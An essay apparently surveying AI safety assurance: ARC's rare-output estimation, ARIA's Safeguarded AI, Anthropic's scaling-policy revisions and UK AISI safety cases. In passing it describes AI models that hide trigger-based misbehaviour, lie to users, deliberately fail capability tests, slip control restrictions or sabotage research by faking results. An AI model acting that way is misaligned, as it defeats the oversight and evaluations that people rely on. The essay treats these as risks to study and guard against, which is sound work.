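If the procedure could determine from an argument that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised the estimate. The researchers ran into obstacles when they tried to design a procedure that was accurate on average in this sense, even for simple kinds of problem.

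In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC also tried estimating the probability of rare outputs in practice, using language models with one to four layers, far smaller than any a company would sell. Some methods searched for inputs that would produce the rare output. Others, closer to what ARC hoped for, extrapolated from the network's internal activity without finding such an input. Both kinds beat ordinary random testing, but searching worked better. This is awkward for ARC, because searching is least useful against a model that misbehaves only when it sees a trigger nobody else can find.

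### Whether theory had a fair trial

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, criticised this kind of research in 2023. He respected Christiano but thought ARC was trying to solve alignment with overcomplicated mathematics. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by crude tricks and intuition, and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way. He was even more sceptical of MIRI's abstract work on decision theory.

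Theorists can reply that very few people have tried, and Aschenbrenner's own figures support them. He accepted an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and only some of the 300 did theory. He also argued that the lack of progress on alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable, because the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. That argument applies as much to theory as to the experiments he preferred.

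But the theorists' reply only explains why they have few results, and gives developers nothing to use in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's argument from the history of deep learning is weaker for safety than for performance, because an engineer can see when a trick has made a model better at chess, but may not see when it has only taught the model to hide its mistakes. He also called it embarrassing that the companies' plan, improvising with slightly smarter AI, was the best anyone had.

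### Safeguarded AI's three parts

Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI had a way to get strong guarantees without first understanding the AI. ARIA gives the programme £59 million in *Safeguarded AI*, its page on the work. The original design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves, including what people are unsure about.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of harm.
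- A verifier checks a proof that the AI's proposed action or program meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI finds both the solution and the proof. The verifier can be a small program that people trust, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

In a proof for a power grid, for example, the AI might propose a control program and a danger score for every state the grid could be in. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 for any disaster state. The verifier then checks that, whatever state the grid is in, the program never makes the expected score at the next step higher than the current one. If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance that it ever reaches a disaster is at most one in a thousand. Similarly, a gambler who starts with a tenth of a penny and plays only fair games has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever holding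 a pound.

This guarantee holds whatever the AI's motives, because a sound verifier would reject a false proof even if a deceptive AI proposed the controller. But it depends on the world model. If the model leaves out a way for a storm to bring down the lines, the proof does not cover that failure. Nora Ammann acknowledges in the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that as AI does more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that detect when the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

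The method suits power grids, firewalls and supply chains better than a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a mathematical model of everything a person might do after reading its advice.

### What changed in the programme

Safeguarded AI was originally meant to influence how companies release AI. It would show that powerful AI could be profitable under mathematical guarantees, which would help build agreement that everyone should meet a demanding standard and release such AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

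ARIA gave up part of this plan before Dalrymple's new estimate. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping at once. Ammann writes that £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, moved from training specialised AI to building better mathematical tools.

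ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. It says rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The demonstration was meant to offer companies an alternative to a general-purpose chatbot, but they released high-risk AI without waiting for it. Ammann says ARIA also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

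The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect power grids and water systems that have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. ARIA plans to release its tools openly, and AI companies could use them to train models. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests, because the code has to work in every case the specification covers.

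ARIA has narrowed the purpose of its guarantees, though its definition of a guarantee is no weaker. A proven firewall makes society harder to attack, including by AI, but doesn't show that any AI is aligned. ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of progress and the lack of agreement, and neither is evidence that powerful AI needs less checking.

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in the spring of 2026 and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine. ARIA's directors usually serve for three years, and Dalrymple had served almost three.

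### Dalrymple's new estimate

Transformer reported that Dalrymple had cut his estimate from 40–50% to 5–8%, and that the lower figure applied even if nobody made further progress on alignment. He explained his reasons in two online dialogues under his usual name, davidad.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with an AI safety teacher who writes as Vals, he describes changing his mind twice. Around 2012 he was not worried about AI, because he thought advanced minds would naturally come to value something good. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he realised that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without acquiring any wisdom. Language models changed his mind back, because they learn from all of human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He now thinks they are "in the right basin", meaning that they have flaws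 but further development, including AI improving itself, will probably make them better. He still considers a risk of 5–8% unacceptable.

Most of Dalrymple's evidence comes from talking to the models. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says that benchmarks measure the relevant kind of goodness poorly, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that models regularly lie to him and that their moral views depend heavily on how someone asks. He also thinks that people adapt their thinking to anything they spend a long time with. Dalrymple agrees that models still often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam, and who will improve with practice.

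Ivan Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either the models had fooled Dalrymple, one of the people who best understood the danger, or technical alignment was basically solved. He later told readers not to treat his summary as a fair account of Dalrymple's views. There is also a third possibility, that Dalrymple is right about present models and wrong about how they will develop. One person in the discussion doubted that anyone could have enough evidence about today's AI to know that its good behaviour would survive a change in how people build it. Another suspected that Dalrymple's view came from affection rather than manipulation, because people who spend years on a subject tend to grow fond of it and overlook its faults.

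Dalrymple does at least judge some models more harshly than others. *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a July 2026 podcast interview with him, reports that he called OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar" and considered two recent Claude models a step backwards. It also puts his estimate at under 5%, down from above 70% in 2022. The introduction, written by the AI model Fable 5, warns readers that Fable 5 has a conflict of interest, since Dalrymple thinks well of it. It also reports that he says he cannot transfer his evidence to other people and tells them not to be swayed by his confidence.

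Even if he is right, his evidence is a poor basis for a public standard, because other people cannot check two hours of his conversation the way they could run a verifier. He spent years on a programme in which anyone could run the verifier, so nobody would have to trust the AI or its makers.

His estimate also leaves out the possibility that people survive but end up sidelined, which many would call a failure. Dalrymple told Vals that he doesn't want recognisably human systems to keep control of the long-term future. The chance of people being sidelined could be high even if the chance of extinction is low, so Dalrymple's estimate cannot show that Carlsmith's standard of safety is close to being met.

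### Sequent, later Resolution

Five months after Dalrymple's revision, another group of specialists reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Sequent's launch announcement, which co-founder Jacob Pfau posted on 10 June 2026, has a section headed "Alignment is not on track". The founders, who now work under the name Resolution, argue that the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to justify confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. They describe most of the companies' methods as reactive, meaning that they work but give no principled account of when they will fail.

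The founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work with Timaeus. Irving had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he was familiar with the methods he was criticising.

They promise less than MIRI once wanted. They say people would ideally prove an approach safe before building a superintelligence with it, but that the world will probably have to settle for much less. They are looking for good reasons to think that behaviour observed in training will carry over to situations people can't control.

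One possible reason is a better theory of how networks learn. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In a simplified form, it gives each way of solving a task a score:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ is larger for solutions that require the network's numbers to be set more precisely. An idealised learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose a crude rule has an error of 0.30 and a λ of 100, while a subtler one has an error of 0.29 and a λ of 500. With 1,000 examples, F is about 991 for the crude rule and 3,744 for the subtle one, so the learner favours the crude rule. With a million examples, F is about 301,000 for the crude rule and 297,000 for the subtle one, so it favours the subtle rule. The switch comes at roughly 530,000 examples.

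If researchers could predict such switches in real networks, they would know when a change to the training data was most likely to affect what a model learns. But the formula describes an idealised learner, and companies train networks differently, so researchers need experiments to find out how far it applies. Resolution says that Timaeus has connected its theory to practical work on networks with billions of parameters. It also concedes that the theory might show developers which controls to adjust but not how to set them.

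The other possible reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training method, such as Irving's debate, will bring the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not expect to prove it for real neural networks. Such a theorem may not give the amount of training needed, so a developer would still have to judge whether a particular run had reached it.

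The founders think these approaches could fill each other's gaps. For example, a theorem might show that two debating AIs are safe once each has found its best strategy, but the theorem is useless if training never leads them to those strategies. A theory of learning might predict whether it will. Researchers in separate organisations might exchange such ideas every six months, which leaves time for only a few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

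Resolution also plans to automate much of its research. Frontier models have begun to produce new mathematics, and the founders argue that theory helps filter out false progress because an idea has to survive both a proof and an experiment. This reasonably answers part of the case that Irving and other colleagues had made four weeks earlier in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and choosing them takes the kind of judgement that they had said was hard to automate. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AIs is secretly working against them.

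### Why theory had so little influence

Lack of results is the best-supported explanation. Even Resolution, which could be expected to favor theory, says that no non-profit theory group has yet affected how companies train their largest models. A company choosing how to train a model in 2022 could use RLHF straight away, while ARC was still working out what a heuristic argument should be. Companies could adopt the weaker standard without theory having failed, because theory had no method ready for them to use.

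Lack of money explains some of this, but less over time. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a guaranteed $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The full amount would have covered more than 20 years of MIRI's highest annual spending. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had also run a £30 million fund for alignment research. Theory groups still had little money compared with the companies, and years of small budgets may be one reason they have few results to show, but donors now seem willing to fund theory before it succeeds.

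Christiano and Irving both left AI companies for research elsewhere, although Christiano left ARC for a US government job in 2024. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities but cannot match the shares that companies offer. It wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders admit that experienced researchers are already scarce and that their hiring may worsen the shortage for others. They also brought Timaeus's leaders with them. Resolution may therefore add less new theory than its budget suggests, at least at first.

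ARIA found that governments were unlikely to agree in time to require its gatekeeper, and companies released powerful models without one. But some people inside the companies still want what the theorists are trying to produce. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Sequent's launch in *Import AI 461*, although Sequent's founders had just criticised companies like his. He thinks the present approach is more or less fine for current systems, since developers can watch for failures and fix them, but that people need better methods before AI starts to improve itself. Clark's support didn't require Anthropic to stop any work, so it shows that he is interested in theory but not that the company would wait for it.

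The shift to testing therefore mostly came before the setbacks for theory, and it helped cause at least one of them, since ARIA changed its plans after companies released powerful AI without guarantees. The lack of a usable theory then made the new standard harder to challenge, because critics could call test results inadequate but could not offer developers a better certificate. Resolution also hopes to challenge the standard by finding proofs and experiments that show why alignment is hard. Its founders gave "We might need to yell" as one reason for staying outside the companies.

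## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Theorists could not certify that a model was safe, but companies still had to decide whether to train and release their next models. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rule for making that decision. Anthropic said it was the first major AI company to publish one, and credited the idea to Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Anthropic compared AI to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost. Developers in that position have to keep checking for dangerous new abilities and decide in advance what they will do if they find one.

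A policy like this is called a frontier safety framework. It replaces the question of whether alignment is solved with two questions about a particular model: has it crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, and are the safeguards for that threshold in place?

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the day, including Claude 2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people build biological weapons. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own.

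The policy required two kinds of safeguards for each level. Anthropic needed containment measures, mainly security against theft, before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used the model, even inside the company. For ASL-3, the deployment measures included a test that the model passed only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours attacking it without getting seriously dangerous help.

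Anthropic also tried to detect when a model was approaching a threshold. It would test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. If the ability would appear at 600 units, for example, the test should trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger the test, but its next test would come at 396, still short of 600.

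If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the result was correct. If it was, training would not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, and executives would consider deleting them. But Anthropic could also decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training, so the promise always depended partly on Anthropic's judgement of its own tests.

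Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A footnote to the policy said that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments, but only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

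Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define its tests before training any ASL-3 model. When Anthropic announced the policy, it suggested that ASL-4 might require using a model's inner workings to show that the model was unlikely to do anything catastrophic, which nobody knew how to do. This is fairly close to what Soares and Fallenstein had asked for in 2014. The first framework therefore put off the hardest part until models became dangerous enough to need it, without clearly lowering the standard of evidence for very powerful AI.

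### Early revisions

After a year, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one domain to give the sixfold margin, and it had no way to predict such a margin with confidence. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and required testing every six months instead of every three. Early signs of self-replication no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, because Anthropic had decided they did not need such strong safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

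In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests one level ahead. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it activated ASL-3 safeguards. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from many people getting access to an unguarded one. That argument may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

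The central promise remained after these changes. The May version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

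| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Rivals have dangerous models | This does not excuse Anthropic's own | Anthropic may use this to justify going ahead, with approval from its board |
| Requirements for future models | A set of safeguards for each level | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
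| Anthropic's own plans | Conditions it must meet before continuing | Mostly public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Published evidence | Test results where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic distinguished the commitments it would keep regardless of what its rivals did from its recommendations for the whole industry. It remained firmly committed to maintaining safeguards at least as strong as those of ASL-3. For more capable systems, it recommended that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but said it could not commit to doing so if other developers did not.

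Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and marked it complete in October. Setting public goals can clearly help the company get work done, but if it misses one, it has to explain why, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the next model.

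Risk Reports may be the largest improvement. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explain what the models can do, how the safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic promised to admit when a model posed a significant risk, even if rivals' models made its own contribution small. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model, one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and the public version leaves out information that matters. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, but if the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

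Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first requires that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument for safety, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second situation, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic will wait until it has matched them.

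This leaves out the case that people worry about most, in which Anthropic and a careless rival are close together. That case is also the most likely. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic later added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July 2026 the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise to pause much more easily than to a promise to consider pausing.

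OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, also have clauses about competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and allows the company's own adoption of them to depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's clause differs from both because it makes a lead over rivals a condition for delay.

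### What passing looks like

Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk shows how unclear a threshold can be in practice. Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its models needed them.

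The policy has a higher threshold for AI that helps people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026, a model would cross it by significantly helping a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic revised this in May. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that makes such a team much faster but can't replace the specialist would not cross the threshold.

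Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the revised threshold was strictly harder to cross, which weakened the policy again. He also criticised Anthropic for calling the revision a clarification when it released Claude Opus 4.8. His main complaint seems right, since a threshold that is harder to cross is less likely to require new safeguards. But the July threshold is easier to cross in one respect, because it counts weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19, while the February version counted only those that could do far more.

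Anthropic often assesses misalignment by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, explains that the model shows no new worrying properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but an error in the first rating carries over to every model that relies on it. The first rating depends largely on how a model behaves in tests that it may recognise as tests.

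Anthropic has found it hardest to say whether AI is greatly speeding up AI research. Under the July policy, a model crosses the threshold for this if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees, or expects to see, AI progress double in speed, plausibly because of automation. For example, if a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed is worth an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). Doubling researchers' output isn't enough, because it may not double the rate of progress.

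On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force. But it admitted that confidence was becoming harder to reach and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

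In November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of the findings matched his own. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing others how to go faster, and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

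Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The framework began with tests of a particular model, but here Anthropic relied on a forecast about the whole company.

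### Bad specification or competition

The first commitments were badly specified. Anthropic had promised a safety margin that it could not measure. The tests for whether a model was dangerous were often inconclusive. Anthropic had also committed to future safeguards before anyone knew what they would be. These problems are good reasons to replace fixed lists of safeguards with arguments that reviewers can examine.

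They are not reasons to make a pause depend on having a lead, because Anthropic had rewritten its tests and safeguards in 2024 without giving up its promise to pause, and could have done so again. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic attributed the new approach to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

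In 2023, Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary. In its 2026 announcement of version 3.0, it said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. It also cited a report in which the think tank RAND judged that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

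The RAND example is weaker than it looks because it concerns RAND's fifth and highest level of security, while Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth for AI that automates research. The fourth level may still be too difficult for one company to reach, but the report's remark about the fifth doesn't show that.

The argument about careless rivals concerns whether a pause would make the world safer. It is not evidence that Anthropic's own model is safe, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices. He calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to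 believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The timing also suggests that competition mattered. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold. But crossing that threshold would first have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models, and Anthropic was already publishing such reports. It was probably more concerned about the expensive safeguards further ahead. It wrote that no careful developer had yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind careless ones, but that such a choice was likely enough to prepare for.

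Critics see the rewrite as part of a pattern. Nathan Calvin, who has criticised Anthropic's approach to legislation, listed the company's decision to abandon unilateral commitments alongside its deals for $500 billion worth of computing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, which listed choices that had lost the company money or political support, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but not that it would give up its position in the race, which the old promise could have required.

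Anthropic no longer promises in advance to stop when its safeguards are not ready, but it can still slow down voluntarily, and it now decides when and for how long. Transformer's February 2026 headline, "The end of voluntary pauses", was therefore slightly too strong. On 30 November, weeks after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, even though no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

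## The UK AI Security Institute and the safety case

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of very capable AI make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Engineers in other dangerous industries make such arguments in a standard form called a safety case. Since 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models and researches how to make them safe, has been trying to adapt the safety case to advanced AI. The institute works with AI companies but has no model to sell, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why it chose this standard.

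### From nuclear plants to software

According to Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers had traditionally made systems safe by following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because the rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. British regulations of 1992 required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. The method has since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars.

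A safety case has four parts. The scope defines which system the case covers and how people will use it. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument gives the reasons the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The developer has to overcome a presumption that the system is unsafe.

Developers often write a safety case using claims, arguments and evidence. They start with a claim that the system is safe and break it into smaller claims, until each is small enough to support with evidence. Suppose one of these is that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and the evidence is that it failed a set of relevant tests. The developer then needs an argument that failing the tests shows the model lacks the ability, perhaps because skilled testers tried hard to draw it out. The developer should also address any "defeater", a possibility that would undermine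 the evidence if true, such as the model having failed on purpose.

In the older industries, work on a safety case begins before anyone builds the system. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest. They record the remaining risk, and a named person or body decides whether to accept it. British regulation generally requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows developers to stop when the effort or expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developers keep updating the safety case until they take the system out of service.

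There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work. Critics say they can give false assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

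### Four ways to argue that an AI is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a way to apply the method to AI that could cause a catastrophe, and sorted the possible arguments into four types.

| Type of argument | What the developer claims | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may miss a strategy, or extra software, that would make it dangerous |
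| Control | The AI could not cause a catastrophe while certain restrictions are in place | The AI or its users may find a way around the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended | It may behave differently outside the tests, or be waiting for a good opportunity |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe | The advisers may not be trustworthy themselves |

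Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as AI improved. Inability and control arguments do not require the AI to have good goals, so a developer could make a sound safety case for a badly aligned model if it was weak enough or well enough contained. Developers can therefore postpone solving alignment until they need to argue that the AI is trustworthy. Deference arguments depend on someone having already shown that the AI advisers are trustworthy.

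Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments on whether developers could use them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three. They thought the two main ways to show that a model would stay trustworthy would probably require fundamental research advances.

A developer following their method would define the whole system, including the people and software around the AI, and list the outcomes it must not cause. The developer would then justify its assumptions about the setting, examine each part separately, and finally check whether the parts could cause a disaster together. For example, a model might be harmless alone but dangerous when thousands of copies can cooperate.

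In October 2024 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They distinguished a safety case from a company policy such as Anthropic's, which sets rules for all of the company's leading models. A safety case is about one system, and it must also justify the policy. The developer has to show that the model is below the company's danger threshold and explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough.

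Neither paper settled how safe a system must be. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period of use. Buhl and colleagues' example was less than one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the period of use is one year, the second figure is 10,000 times stricter, although the harms in both papers are of broadly similar size. Two developers could therefore write equally well-structured safety cases to very different standards.

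### Who took the safety case into government

The authorship and dates suggest that alignment researchers took the idea of safety cases to officials, even though officials are the ones who need something they can check.

Clymer and colleagues worked outside government, and included academics at Harvard and Cambridge and a member of the Center for AI Policy. They proposed a form for the assurance that some legislators already wanted, partly in response to vague demands for evidence. For example, a proposed California bill would have required a "positive safety determination" without explaining how to make one.

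Later in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out its own research agenda in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote it. The institute had hired him as research director and described him as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers. Another senior recruit, Jade Leung, had come from OpenAI.

The agenda took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, but its examples of the idea in AI came from companies. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its early thinking about ASL-4, and Google DeepMind's framework already used the term "safety case". The institute was partnering with two leading AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It planned to hire machine-learning scientists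 first, although it was also talking to researchers in system safety.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety Cases* page lists five later papers, published between December 2024 and June 2025. Buhl joined the institute and helped write several, and Clymer worked with its staff on others. None of the papers discussed here describes a minister or regulator asking for safety cases, though officials may have done so privately. Governments had obtained promises from 16 companies to publish safety frameworks, which are less demanding than safety cases.

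Alignment researchers therefore seem to have brought the vocabulary into the new institute, but they borrowed it from British officials and engineers who had used it for decades. The researchers also expected it to be useful to government. In *Safety Cases* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that the method can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* reports a similar argument by Lucas Teixeira and others, who see safety cases as "boundary objects", documents that let basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together.

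Irving also had a technical reason. According to the agenda, existing models were too weak to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of their abilities were enough, but developers of stronger models would need evidence beyond such tests. The institute admitted that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024.

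### A safety case based on debate

In the meantime, the institute's researchers wrote safety case sketches, which set out the argument a developer might one day make, including the parts that depend on research nobody has done. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, present what they call the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument.

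The safety case concerns a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do AI research. It addresses the risk that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. They don't ask it questions that depend on value judgements. Another copy of the AI can advise the developers but cannot run code, and it would need a separate, similar safety case.

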